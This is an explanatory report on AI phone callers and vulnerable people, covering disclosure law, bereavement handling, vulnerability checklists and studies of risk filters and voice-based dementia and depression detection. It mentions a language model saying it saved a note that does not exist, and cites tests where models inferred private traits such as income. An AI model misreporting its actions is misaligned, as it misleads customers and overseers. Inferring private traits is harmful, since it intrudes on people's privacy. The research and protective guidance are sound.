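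When someone asks an operator to stop calling, it should keep her details on a "do not contact" list, according to the ICO's *What else do we need to consider?* If it deletes them instead, nothing will show that she objected when her number appears on the next list it buys. US companies must also keep their own do-not-call lists. The FCC drafted a proposal in 2025 to delete that requirement but dropped the proposal at a commissioner's request, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted FNPRM and Public Notice Proposing to Enhance Robocall Protections* (2025).

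A request to stop can be hard to recognise, because few confused people will say that they withdraw consent. The request may sound more like "I don't think I need any more of these, dear". At present, Americans can withdraw consent in any reasonable way. A draft order of September 2026, the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), would let companies designate a single method. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer group, supported the change on condition that the method is easy and automated. But someone who cannot follow an automated menu could not use one to stop the calls. An AI caller can understand a request made in ordinary words, and the operator should act on it even if the law would allow the operator to accept requests only through a website.

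The same draft deals with how much a request to stop calls should cover. Under a rule that the FCC has postponed to 31 January 2027, a customer who tells her bank to stop its automated payment reminders would also lose its automated fraud alerts. The draft would let companies treat a refusal of one kind of informational call as covering only that kind. That suits vulnerable people, who may need fraud alerts more than most. An operator can apply the same idea to its own files by keeping "do not sell to" separate from "do not call", since a man with dementia may belong on the first list and still want his weekly wellness call.

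Death records lag behind deaths. The US Social Security Administration keeps a national file, but for roughly three years after a death, only certified users can see the record. In Britain, companies buy suppression files that rely partly on reports from bereaved families. An operator that screened its list last month will therefore still call some recently bereaved households.

A power of attorney lets a person appoint someone, often a son or daughter, to act for her. In England and Wales, an attorney for money matters may start acting while the person can still decide for herself, if she allows it, so an entry in the register does not show that she lacks capacity. US brokerage firms must make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact from each customer, so that staff have someone to ring if they suspect exploitation. A trusted contact has less power than an attorney and cannot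 give orders on the account. He may also be the person exploiting the customer, so the operator should tell him no more than it has to.

### What the first sentences must contain

The EU has the most detailed rules on openings. Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of AI systems that talk to people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI. A 2026 amendment postponed other parts of the Act but not this one, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The provider is usually the company that built the system, but an operator that commissions its own AI caller and runs it under its own name is also a provider. Fines reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

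The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but they show how regulators are likely to read the article. They call for a spoken statement at the start of a call that the caller is an AI. A tone, a jingle or a vague reference to an "assistant" is not enough. The system should also say on whose behalf it is calling. Providers may skip the disclosure if it is obvious that the caller is an AI, but not for a service open to the general public, because it may not be obvious to older and disabled people. Reminders during the call are "likely to be necessary" with vulnerable people and on subjects such as insurance and health. The system must also say that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about it.

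US federal rules require artificial-voice messages to identify the business responsible at the start. Sales messages must also offer an automated way to opt out almost immediately afterwards. In 2024 the FCC proposed that callers also disclose the use of an AI voice at the beginning of each call, according to JD Supra, but the proposal is not binding.

State laws fill part of the gap. California's 2019 bot law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something, but it covers only online bots. A separate California law requires certain automated calls to include a notice that the voice is artificial. Maine forbids businesses from letting an AI chatbot pass for human without clear notice, and its definition of a chatbot includes spoken conversation. Utah requires disclosure only when the customer clearly asks, except in certain high-risk dealings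 with licensed professions. This rule doesn't help people who never suspect that the caller is an AI, because they won't ask.

Britain has no general law that makes an AI caller say that it is an AI. Automated sales calls must give the name of the organisation and a contact address or free number. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading sales practices and takes account of consumers who are vulnerable because of their age, health or circumstances. An operator that conceals from an 85-year-old that the caller is an AI therefore takes a legal risk.

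An opening that would work in all these places might be: "Hello, this is a computer calling from Fairmead Water. I'm not a real person. Is now a good time to talk?" It takes about eight seconds, names the company before asking for anything, avoids the letters "AI", and ends with a question the listener can answer with "no". A sales call would need to give the contact number and the opt-out straight afterwards.

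### When a widow answers

Suppose Fairmead's AI caller rings about a pipe insurance plan in Peter Hale's name. Peter died five weeks ago, and his widow, Joan, picks up. With the opening above, the AI doesn't ask her for Peter by name, and it can then ask whether she is the right person to talk to about the plan. On some calls, the AI has to ask for the customer by name, because telling the wrong person about a debt or a test result would breach the customer's privacy. When a call like this is due and the account shows any hint of a death, such as returned post, a human should place it.

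When Joan says, "He's not here," the caller can ask whether there is someone else it should speak to about the plan, which lets her explain as much or as little as she likes. It should not ask when he will be back. If she says that Peter has died, one short sentence of sympathy is enough, because a machine that claims to share her grief is pretending. The caller then tells her that the company will stop ringing for Peter, offers her a person to talk to or a number for later, and ends the call. It does not ask for the date of death or, as a sales script would, offer to put the plan in her name. If the plan is about to lapse, a letter or a trained colleague can tell her.

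Peter's consent probably does not cover further automated sales calls to the house. The British regulations require consent from the line's subscriber, and the American Act requires it from the "called party". Both terms now most naturally refer to Joan, who has not consented.

The operator should stop the calls at once, in every campaign and at every contractor, without waiting for proof, because wrongly cancelling a sales call costs the company almost nothing. But a member of staff should confirm the death before anyone closes Peter's account or changes anything beyond the calling list. Joan may be confused, or whoever answered may be lying, and a living man recorded as dead could lose his insurance or his weekly wellness call.

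In a harder version, Peter has died, but Joan has dementia and says that he is at work and will be home at six. The AI caller doesn't know he is dead, and if it rings at six every evening, it will keep asking a widow for her husband. Limiting it to one further attempt, followed by a letter, reduces the harm. A wellness caller that rings to speak to Joan herself may hear the same thing and know from her file that Peter is dead. It should not correct her, because she might experience the news as if for the first time. It can ask her what Peter is like without agreeing that he is at work.

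### Whether a confused person can understand "I am an AI"

Without experiments on people with cognitive impairment, the best available approach is to consider what understanding the sentence involves. Joan has to hear it, know the words, remember it for the rest of the call and use it when she decides what to do. Repeating and rephrasing help with only some of these steps.

Repeating the sentence helps if she missed it or forgets it. She is likely to have missed it, because people are still putting the receiver to their ear in the first few seconds. A woman who cannot remember a fact for three minutes may still use it well enough just after hearing it, so the most useful place for a reminder is directly before a question that matters, such as whether she would like a nurse to ring. Reminders on a timer would interrupt her at random, and the Commission warns that people stop noticing notices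 they encounter too often.

Rephrasing helps if an older listener does not know the term "AI". The Commission's sample sentence for telephone calls, "This is an AI-powered assistant", is a poor choice because only those two letters tell her that the caller is a machine. If she misses them, she hears that an assistant is calling. "I'm a computer, not a person" is clearer because it uses words she has known for decades.

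Neither method ensures that she can use the information. She would need to understand that the friendly voice will not be offended if she hangs up, that it may be recording her, and that it shows interest in her grandchildren because it was instructed to. Many people without an impairment do not think this through. The political calls shifted people's views even though those people knew the caller was an AI.

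Joan's response to a second disclosure gives the operator some evidence of whether she has understood. If the caller has said twice, in plain words, that it is a computer, and she then asks whether it has far to travel home tonight, she has probably not understood. One such remark could be a joke, and many people thank machines out of habit. But if she keeps treating the caller as a person, a third explanation is unlikely to help, and the caller should not ask her to buy, give or agree to anything on that call.

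## Recognising vulnerability from what the person says

Joan's question about the journey home is an unusually clear cue. Most of what a vulnerable person says on the telephone could also come from someone who is hard of hearing, busy or bored. An AI caller therefore has to combine several weak cues and find out which explanation is right. In a cascaded system, most of those cues must come from the person's words.

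### Cues and their innocent explanations

Some people tell the caller that they are ill or recently widowed, but an operator cannot rely on this. *Vulnerability*, a guide for debt collectors (Fitch, Evans and Trend, 2017), cites a survey of nearly 5,500 people with experience of mental health problems, in which eight in ten had chosen not to tell a creditor about them. The most common reason, given by 60%, was that they didn't know it would make any difference. An AI caller can address this by mentioning early in the call that extra time or help is available.

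Guidance for human staff describes many cues that are less direct. The table below draws on three guides: the Chartered Institute of Fundraising's *Treating donors fairly*; the Government Debt Management Function's *Debt Management Vulnerability Toolkit for frontline debt management staff* (2023), which is for British public bodies; and *Vulnerability* (2017), a guide for lenders by Fitch, Evans and colleagues.

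| Cue | Whom it may point to | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "My husband used to do this" | Bereaved people | They divorced, or he got tired of paperwork |
| The same question again | People with cognitive impairment | Poor hearing, a bad line or an unclear answer |
| A lost thread | People with cognitive impairment or in distress | Someone came to the door, or English is her second language |
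| "Yes" to everything | People with cognitive impairment, older people who cannot hear well | Politeness, or a wish to end the call |
| Answers that conflict | People with cognitive impairment | She changed her mind, or the caller asked two things at once |
| Another voice prompting her | Any of the four groups | A relative is helping her to hear |
| "There's no point any more" | People in distress, bereaved people | A figure of speech, or a remark about her broadband |

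The Chartered Institute warns that such a sign, or the lack of one, is unlikely to settle whether someone is vulnerable. But the caller can often narrow down the possible explanations. A man who immediately says "What was that?" probably didn't hear. If he learns that Fairmead Water is calling, replies sensibly, and then asks who is calling three minutes later, poor hearing is no longer a good explanation.

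Constant agreement is a sign of vulnerability that is easy to miss, because a sales system counts each "yes" as progress. Fitch and colleagues advise lenders to notice customers who answer only "yes" or "no", or who repeat the last thing they heard. An AI caller can test for this by asking a question that can't be answered with "yes", such as whether Tuesday or Thursday would suit better. If the person replies "Yes, lovely", that is a much stronger cue than another "yes" to the offer.

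Someone else in the room may be helping the person on the call or threatening them. The government toolkit lists taking instructions from a partner as a possible sign of economic abuse, in which one person controls another's money. But many people with dementia can manage a conversation only with a relative's help. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a voice agent that interviewed 30 adults with suspected dementia and accepted answers from either the patient or the relative alongside. If the transcript doesn't label its speakers, a husband's "no" and his wife's "yes" may look to the language model like one confused person contradicting herself.

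An AI caller should act on weaker signs of hopelessness than it would require for other cues. According to the debt collectors' guide, one in four frontline staff had spoken within the past year to at least one customer they seriously believed might kill themselves. "I shan't be needing it much longer" may mean that the person is moving house, or it may be a figure of speech, as such remarks often were on the Korean wellness calls. Asking can help to clarify, and the toolkit recommends polite, direct questions, including whether the person has a plan and whether anyone is with them. An AI caller that hears a possible reference to suicide should ask about it and bring in a human, rather than decide for itself that the person was joking.

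### TEXAS: what to do when someone discloses

Human call handlers use a drill called TEXAS when a customer reveals an illness, a death or some other difficulty. Fitch and a colleague introduced an early version in 2010, after finding that many debt collectors noted down customers' mental health problems without asking permission. The letters stand for five steps:

- **Thank** the person for telling you.
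- **Explain** how the organisation will use the information.
- **eXplicit consent:** ask permission to record it.
- **Ask** how the situation affects her, and whether anyone helps her.
- **Signpost** her to a specialist colleague or an outside service.

Suppose a customer rings Fairmead about a bill and mentions that she hasn't been able to concentrate since her sister died. The AI caller thanks her, explains that a note on the account would give her longer to pay, and asks whether it may add one. Then it asks whether anyone helps her with bills and offers to put her through to a colleague. On a sales call, most of this is unnecessary because the AI caller should end the conversation anyway.

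If a person only hints at a problem, the handler has to raise it. Fitch and colleagues suggest a plain question such as "is everything OK at the moment?" Many people say they are fine out of habit, so the guide recommends gently offering help once more and then accepting the answer. An AI caller needs a firm limit on how many times it asks, because software can keep asking politely for as long as the person stays on the line.

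Practice improved while TEXAS was spreading. Six firms were surveyed in both 2010 and 2016, and the share of their frontline staff who never explained how they would use the information fell from 40% to 6%. The share who never asked for explicit consent fell from 42% to zero. All six firms had adopted TEXAS in the meantime, but so had nearly every other firm in the 2016 survey, so there was no proper comparison group. The figures are also self-reported by staff.

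Software can prevent an AI caller from skipping steps, which was the original problem with human staff. But a language model can produce the sentence "I've made a note of that" when no note exists, so the operator should allow the sentence only after the customer database confirms that the note was saved.

The consent step is also awkward for someone who seems confused, because she has to decide about her personal data while her ability to decide is in doubt. The toolkit points out that organisations may have a legal basis other than consent for keeping such information. The AI caller does not need her permission to slow down and stop selling for the rest of the call, whatever the operator decides about the record.

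### BRUCE: looking for difficulty with a decision

BRUCE is a checklist for recognising vulnerability in people who have not disclosed it. The handler listens to the person's behaviour and talk (B) for signs of difficulty with remembering (R), understanding (U), communicating (C) or evaluating (E). These four abilities correspond closely to the parts of decision-making capacity. The Fundraising Regulator's *Donors in vulnerable circumstances* recommends BRUCE to British charities and tells them to take the document's guidance into account when they use AI. It also warns that assuming someone is vulnerable because of their age or disability could be discriminatory.

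The lending guide illustrates the checklist with Robert, a 24-year-old shop worker whose medical treatment has affected his memory and concentration. He tells the lender he is extremely confident about the loan he wants. He then goes quiet twice, asks the handler to repeat herself and cannot recall some of his own details. He had got tired and picked the first repayment option on the list. A system that checked only for old age or a lack of confidence would not have recognised him as vulnerable.

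People also find such difficulties hard to recognise. Only 9% of the 1,524 frontline lending staff surveyed by Fitch and colleagues found it easy to identify customers with limited mental capacity. Some lenders tried asking every customer a single standard question about capacity. The guide advises against relying on this question, because customers may not know about their difficulty or may fear being refused the loan if they admit it.

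An AI caller could apply BRUCE by running a second program that answers a few fixed questions about the transcript after each reply: whether the person has asked for something the caller already told them, whether any of their answers conflict, and whether they have said anything about the offer in their own words. Such a program can compare what the person said in the second minute of a call with what they said in the ninth, which a tired human may fail to do.

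"Evaluating" is the hardest part of the acronym for software to assess, because a customer can make an unwise choice after careful thought. The program can check whether the customer gives any reason connected with the offer, such as a pipe that burst last winter, but it should not judge whether the reason is good.

Some memory problems become visible only across several calls. In Just's *Mrs Donaldson*, a training dialogue from an insurer, a customer rings to borrow another £10,000 through her mortgage policy. The handler's notes show that she called three days earlier, and he is already processing her request. She doesn't remember the call and jokes that she must have missed her morning coffee. The training guidance is to offer her a written summary and not to assume that she has lost capacity. Without the earlier notes, an AI caller would have only her clear, cheerful request to go on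 and might process the loan twice.

### Asking the person to say the offer back

The most direct way to check that a person understands an offer is to ask them to explain it. The lending guide suggests questions that begin "tell me, in your own words" and ask what the product is for and what the customer will have to repay. An AI caller can present this as a check on its own explanation: "I want to be sure I explained that properly. What would you be paying, and when?"

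Suppose Fairmead's pipe insurance is free for three months and then costs £9 a month. A customer who replies "nine pounds, once the free bit runs out" has understood the main cost. If he replies "It's free, isn't it?", he has misunderstood, but one more explanation may correct that. If he replies "Yes, that's fine", the caller can't tell whether he has understood, although an ordinary sales script would count this as consent.

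The form of a question affects how much a person says. Breithaupt and colleagues began with mostly yes-or-no questions and got short answers from their first five participants, so they rewrote the interview to start with open questions. They also had the agent wait through five seconds of silence before speaking again, or ten when a question needed a longer answer. Ten seconds of silence would feel like a fault on an ordinary sales call, but a person with slow recall may need that long to remember an answer such as "nine pounds".

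A language model can compare the reply with a short list of facts that the operator chose beforehand, and it should not accept a price that is only close to the correct one. The operator should ideally use a separate program for this check from the one making the sale, because a model instructed to sell may judge replies too leniently.

Passing the check shows only that the customer could repeat the main facts a few seconds after hearing them. He may not have considered whether he can afford £9 a month, and he may forget the agreement by the evening. Another customer may fail the check only because he has trouble speaking English, which 44% of staff in the lending survey said was "always" or "often" the reason a customer had difficulty understanding. Both BRUCE and the say-it-back questions come from practical experience and surveys of staff, and the guides give no error rates for either.

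### Detecting risk from text automatically

Many chatbots use a filter, a separate program that reads each message and flags dangerous ones. *GRANDGUARD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such filters notice messages that are risky mainly because the writer is old. One example is asking how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. Another is asking about the highest tower nearby, which is harmless from a tourist but alarming from someone who has just written that life feels meaningless.

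The researchers studied 1,000 posts from an online forum on elder care, 25 reports of harm involving AI, and six earlier studies of what older people, carers and clinicians think of the technology. They used these to list 50 types of risk in five areas: mental well-being, money, medicine, privacy, and what they call toxicity, which includes manipulation and ageism. They then wrote 500 sample messages, used a language model to generate 10,000 more, and kept 3,249 that passed a second check for being realistic and risky. They paired each of these with a harmless message on the same topic and added a set of safe and unsafe chatbot replies, for a total of 10,404 items.

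Existing filters missed most of the risky messages because they had been trained to detect openly harmful content, and a message such as a question about a ceiling light contains none.

| Filter | Risky messages caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 5.7% | 98.9% |
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 | 35.6% | 79.7% |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 38.0% | 93.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b with written rules on older people | 86.0% | 95.2% |
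| Llama Guard 3 after extra training | 96.3% | 96.1% |

After extra training on the researchers' examples, Llama Guard 3 classified 96.2% of messages correctly. When the training examples left out the harmless twins, the filter still caught 96.5% of risky messages, but nearly half of its flags were false alarms. An operator that trains a detector only on calls with vulnerable people should also expect many false alarms.

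The 96.2% is probably higher than any operator would achieve. A language model wrote most of the messages, and the filter was trained and tested on examples made the same way, so it may have learned the generator's style along with the risks. Half of the test messages were risky. The share on real calls would usually be much smaller, so false alarms would make up a far larger share of all alarms.

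Written rules did nearly as well as extra training and are easier for an operator to read and change. One of the researchers' rules is very strict. If a message indicates cognitive decline, the filter flags any request to make a financial, medical or legal decision, unless the person only wants information. That works well as a reason to stop selling, but as a general rule it would obstruct a woman with mild dementia who wants to renew her own home insurance and understands it. The rules also discourage quizzing people on their memory, which is a good reason to limit the say-it-back check to the offer and avoid questions such as what day it is.

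A model can recognise a risk and still respond unsafely. Fan and colleagues gave ten language models 500 of the risky messages, and counted a reply as safe only if it acknowledged the risk to an older person and avoided encouraging it. In a separate test, the models only had to judge whether the messages were safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 95.2% of them as unsafe but replied safely to just 45.0%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the figures were 75.8% and 56.2%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 79.6% and replied safely to 89.8%.

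These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The gap may also overstate how well the models could recognise risk, because a model that called every message unsafe would score 100% for awareness. Still, an operator should not assume that a model able to describe the signs of confusion will change its behaviour when someone shows them.

The researchers narrowed the gap by having a separate program identify the risk and write guidance for the chatbot before it replied. Safe replies rose from 56.2% to 91.7% for GPT-5.1 and from 45.0% to 88.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though one weaker model reached only 47.8%. An AI caller could use the same arrangement, with a detector that reads the transcript and adds an instruction such as "she has asked twice who you are; say it again and do not continue the offer". The detector has to be fast, or the pause before each reply will confuse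 the person further.

These tests used single, complete, typed messages in which the risk lay in what the older person was asking for. On a sales call, the risk usually lies in what the caller is asking for, and the older person may say only "yes", "lovely" and "thank you, dear". Even a repeated question can be recognised only from what came before it. A detector for calls therefore needs the whole conversation, including the AI caller's lines, and operators cannot assume that a detector that scores well on single messages will do as well on calls.

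### When the transcript is wrong

All of these methods depend on the speech recogniser getting the words right, which it does less often for people with dementia. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, on recordings of 83 older Americans reading Amazon Alexa commands such as "turn off the bedroom light". Thirty had no cognitive impairment, 28 had mild impairment according to a screening test, and 25 had dementia.

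Whisper's word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person spoke. It averaged about 0.32 for people with dementia, or roughly one error for every three words, and 0.12 for people without impairment, or roughly one for every eight. The rate for people with mild impairment was about 0.14, too close to 0.12 to count as a real difference.

People with dementia benefited most from the larger version of Whisper. The researchers' regression, which adjusts for age and other differences, implies a gap between people with dementia and people with no impairment of about 22 percentage points with the smaller version and 6 with the larger. Choosing a better recogniser may therefore protect vulnerable people more than any improvement to the detector that uses its output. Both versions were small enough to run on a laptop, and an operator could use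 a stronger model.

Real calls are likely to be harder in other respects. The participants read from a script, so they never searched for a word or lost their way in a sentence, and recognisers generally make fewer errors on read speech than on spontaneous speech. The researchers also left out four people with severe impairment. The researchers regard their results as a conservative estimate and expect that mild impairment might also raise the error rate in ordinary conversation.

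Transcription errors can produce false cues. If Whisper garbles a clear answer, the person appears confused in the transcript that the language model receives. The AI caller may then reply to something the person never said, and when they ask what it is talking about, their question looks like a second sign of confusion. Errors can also hide real cues. If the person asks the same question twice, Whisper may transcribe it differently each time, so a program that checks for repetition misses it.

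It is safer for an AI caller to treat a bad transcript as missing evidence than as a sign of dementia. Cohn and colleagues mention earlier research in which dementia detectors did better with faulty transcripts than with perfect ones, presumably because the errors carried some information. But speech recognisers also make more errors with regional accents, second-language speakers and African American English, so an AI caller that used errors as a cue would flag many people for how they speak.

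Most speech recognisers can give a confidence score for each stretch of text. When the score is low, the AI caller can blame the phone line and ask again in fewer words, and the detector can leave that reply out of its count. For anything binding, the caller should also repeat the reply as it understood it, since losing one word can turn "I don't want it" into "I want it". Most people will correct a mistake when asked "You'd like the insurance, is that right?", but someone who says "yes" to everything will confirm it.

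## Recognising vulnerability from how the person sounds

Speech recognisers make more mistakes with people who have dementia, but a program can time a pause or measure the pitch of a voice without recognising any words. Researchers have therefore tried to detect dementia, depression and strong emotion from sound.

### What a program can measure in a voice

*Cross-Linguistic Acoustic Biomarkers of Cognitive Impairment Across Interactive and Single-Speaker Speech Tasks* (Ikeuchi, Ohtsuki and colleagues, 2026) analysed five sets of recordings of older people speaking English, Spanish, Mandarin or Japanese. Software first identified who was speaking when, so that the interviewer's voice could be excluded. It then calculated more than 250 measures of each person's speech, most of which describe the features below or the finer texture of the sound.

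| Feature | What the program measures | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Silences within the person's turn, and the silence before she answers | Poor hearing, a hard question, a delay on the line |
| Speech rate | Syllables per second | The topic, lifelong habit, a second language |
| Pitch | How high the voice is and how much it moves | Sex, a cold, the language |
| Loudness | The strength of the sound and how it varies | How close she holds the phone |
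| Steadiness | Tiny changes in pitch (jitter) and loudness (shimmer) from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next | A sore throat, the phone's compression of the sound |

An AI caller can time pauses well because it has an exact record of when its question ended. But it still has to subtract the delay on the line, or a bad mobile connection will make the person seem slow to answer.

A classifier turns the measurements into a score. Ikeuchi and colleagues used a random forest, a classifier trained on recordings of people whom doctors have already diagnosed as impaired or healthy. It builds many small decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the average pause lasts longer than a second. The share of trees that classify the person as impaired can serve as the score. The researchers checked the scores on recordings they had kept out of the training.

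The usual measure of such a detector is its AUC, the chance that it gives a random affected person a higher score than a random unaffected one. Suppose two people with dementia score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy people score 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair one of each, and the person with dementia scores higher in three, so the AUC is 0.75. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.0. A figure below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank people the wrong way round. AUC measures only the ranking, so it does not show which score should trigger a flag.

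Ikeuchi and colleagues' smallest group of measurements gave AUCs from 0.67 to 0.79 across the five sets of recordings. The best result came from the recordings most like a phone call, in which 126 Japanese people chatted freely with a psychiatrist. But the classifier had trained on recordings of other people from the same project, who were talking to the same kind of interviewer.

Pauses helped to identify impairment in all five sets. Speech rate helped when people read aloud or described a picture, but less when they chose what to talk about, perhaps because people speed up and slow down as they tell their own stories. Jitter and shimmer helped little in any set, so an operator should be wary of a vendor who claims to detect dementia from a tremor in the voice.

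### How dementia detectors cope with unfamiliar recordings

An operator would use a detector on phones, accents and conversations that were not in its training data. In *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem with four collections of recordings, covering 663 speakers of Mandarin or English. They trained each detector on three collections and tested it on the fourth, repeating this until they had tested on every collection.

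They also checked 70 markers of speech and language one at a time. For 59 of them, people with cognitive impairment scored higher than healthy people in at least one corpus and lower in at least one other. For example, the impaired group was silent for more of the recording in three corpora but for less of it in the fourth. Impaired people spoke faster than healthy people in two corpora and slower in the other two.

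Lu and colleagues' count of 59 includes reversals of any size. A marker with no connection to impairment would point in both directions across four corpora seven times out of eight by chance, which would give about 61 reversals among 70 markers. The result therefore gives little reason to trust most of the markers in a new setting, but it doesn't prove that impairment slows speech in one setting and speeds it up in another. A few markers were consistent. For example, impaired people used a larger share of pronouns in all four corpora, perhaps because "it" and "she" are easier to find than the right noun.

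These results are compatible with Ikeuchi and colleagues' finding that pauses were useful in all five of their datasets. They trained a new classifier for each dataset, so it could learn what a long pause meant there. A detector that an operator buys and uses without retraining it can't do this.

The best ready-made model in Lu and colleagues' comparison used only transcripts, processed with a multilingual language model called XLM-R. Its AUC averaged 0.769 across the four tests, but on the corpus where it did worst it was 0.520, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The better of the two sound-only detectors averaged 0.688 and scored 0.462 on that same corpus.

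To improve on this, the researchers combined the XLM-R score with a score based on four markers that had worked well in the training corpora. Weighting the two scores equally raised the average to 0.785, while giving the markers three-quarters of the weight raised the worst result to 0.615. These figures come from different mixtures, so an operator could not expect both from one detector. The improvement on the worst corpus is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval running from a slight loss to a gain of 0.195.

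The detectors did worst on the only corpus that contained free conversation, which also included picture descriptions and word-listing tests. This corpus was the closest to a phone call, but it differed from the others in many ways, so conversation may not be the reason for the poor results.

Even the averages may be too high. Ikeuchi and colleagues describe Chou, one of the four corpora, as the Mandarin part of another, TAUKADIAL. If the two share speakers, the detectors were tested on some of the same people they were trained on. That could explain why a sound-only detector scored 0.955 on Chou, while Ikeuchi and colleagues' classifier, trained on Chou itself, scored only 0.67. On the two corpora without this problem, the XLM-R detector scored 0.739 and 0.520.

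### Why clinic recordings are a poor guide to phone calls

Many dementia recordings use the same test, in which the person describes the Cookie Theft, a drawing of a kitchen where a child is reaching for the cookies while the sink overflows. Samanta (2026), in *Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection*, trained a simple classifier on transcripts of 166 such descriptions and reached an AUC of 0.85. The words that most strongly indicated a healthy speaker included "window", "sink", "cookie" and "overflowing", while those that indicated Alzheimer's disease included "okay", "oh" and "going".

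The classifier had learned that healthy people name more of the things in the picture. That is useful in a clinic, but a healthy customer who rings Fairmead Water about her bill has no reason to mention a cookie and will probably say "okay" often. Measuring the sound of speech avoids the vocabulary problem, but the task still affects the measurements. Describing a drawing for a minute produces long, uninterrupted speech, while much of what people say on a service call is "yes", "no" and an account number.

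The volunteers in these recordings also differ from the people an AI would call. They know they are being tested, and roughly half of them have an impairment. *CAtCh* (2025) puts the figure at about 19% among Americans aged 65 and over. Some of the diagnoses used to train classifiers may also be wrong. According to *Improved automatic speech-based cognitive assessment using neuropsychologically calibrated diagnostic labels* (2026), participants may report an old diagnosis of mild impairment after it has progressed to dementia, or may be unaware of their condition.

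Recording people at home removes some of these differences. For *PROCESS-2* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026), 400 people in the UK, with an average age of 72, used their own laptops and tablets to talk to an animated agent. They described the Cookie Theft picture, named animals for a minute, and listed words beginning with P. The researchers then measured how far each recording lay from the average for healthy people. Using sound alone, they found no statistically significant difference between healthy people, people with mild impairment and people with dementia on any task, but using transcripts typed by humans, they found differences on the picture and animal tasks. The study compared groups and did not test a finished detector, but words again distinguished the groups better than sound did.

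Even this was a set test, and many of the talking systems that assess cognition also use set tests. Breithaupt and colleagues list earlier systems that give memory and word-listing tasks or run a spoken version of a standard clinical examination. Tasks such as naming animals for a minute would be impractical on a call to renew an insurance policy.

*Pitfalls and Limits in Automatic Dementia Assessment* (2025) describes later dementia as relatively easy to screen for, while early impairment needs a sensitive test. Advanced dementia will often be obvious to an AI caller from the conversation, so analysing the voice would help most with someone who still sounds fine. Huang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, reviewed 83 studies of how to make detectors work in new settings, 14 of them on speech and text.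 Most of the 83 dealt with differences in equipment or recording methods, and few tested whether a detector still works with different kinds of people or in everyday clinical practice.

None of these studies tested a detector on ordinary service or sales calls, so an operator has no good basis for flagging dementia from the voice alone. A wellness service that rings the same woman twice a week could instead compare each call with her earlier ones, though this approach also needs testing. If she usually replies within a second and now takes four, her accent and lifelong habits cannot explain the change, but a new hearing aid or a different phone could. The service should therefore have a human ring her rather than treat the change as a sign of dementia.

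### Depression, distress and grief

Depression detectors have a similar problem with unfamiliar recordings. *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* (Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling, 2026) combined five corpora in three languages, with 590 speakers. When the training and test data both included recordings from every corpus, AUCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.73, depending on how the researchers represented the sound. When they tested on a corpus left out of training, the average AUC fell to between 0.43 and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

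Much of the apparent skill probably came from recognising the corpus. The share of depressed people ranged from 11% in one corpus to 52% in another, and a program could identify a recording's corpus from its sound at least 97.5% of the time. A detector could therefore do fairly well by giving high scores to everyone in the corpus with the highest share of depressed people. Polak and colleagues calculated that knowing only each person's corpus would be enough to achieve an AUC of 0.697.

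An operator could easily make the same mistake. Suppose Fairmead trains a distress detector on 100 calls to its debt line, 50 of them from distressed people, and 100 calls about meter readings, 10 of them from distressed people. A program that gives every debt call the same high score and every meter call the same low one has an AUC of 0.74, counting ties as half right. That AUC would look promising in a sales presentation, but the program could not tell distressed people from others on either line.

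Polak and colleagues tested this explanation by removing some recordings so that each corpus had about the same share of depressed people. Most of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar recordings then disappeared in the two representations of sound they checked. Their classifiers were simple, and a system adapted more thoroughly to the task might do better.

Other results are more encouraging. *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis* (Gonzalez-Machorro, Reichel and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained on English speakers from the general population on German speakers with multiple sclerosis. The models classified 66% correctly, averaged over people with and without depressed mood, compared with 50% for guessing. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) cites earlier work in which detectors trained in one European language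 worked reasonably well in another. Even so, a detector that misclassifies about one person in three provides only a weak cue.

Depression also differs from distress during a call. A man who has been depressed for months may book a boiler service in an even voice, while a woman with no mental illness may be in tears because her dog died that morning. The AI caller needs to notice the woman's distress, which a depression detector was not designed to do.

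None of these studies tests whether a system can detect grief from a person's voice. An operator should treat any claim that it can as unproven, particularly since many bereaved people sound composed. A remark such as "my husband used to do this" is much better evidence of bereavement.

### Guessing age and other traits

An AI caller might also try to estimate a person's age. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 22 tests of how speech models behave, tested whether models could recognise age from a voice. The best model was right 76.0% of the time, compared with 95.0% for human listeners, and age was the hardest trait for the models to recognise. Most of the voices were synthetic. The researchers also sorted them only into broad groups, such as middle-aged and older, so the result does not show whether a model could tell a 65-year-old from an 85-year-old.

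Estimating age from voice more accurately would not help much, because most older people do not have dementia and an operator can usually find a customer's date of birth in its own records.

Models will often guess at more sensitive matters when asked. Wang and colleagues played models real voice clips and asked about five private attributes, including income, which the models should have refused to infer. Mimo-Audio refused 0.13% of the time and Qwen3-Omni 0.26%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio refused most often, at 44.7%. Gemini-3-Flash picked the correct income group in 51.7% of cases, compared with 33.3% by chance.

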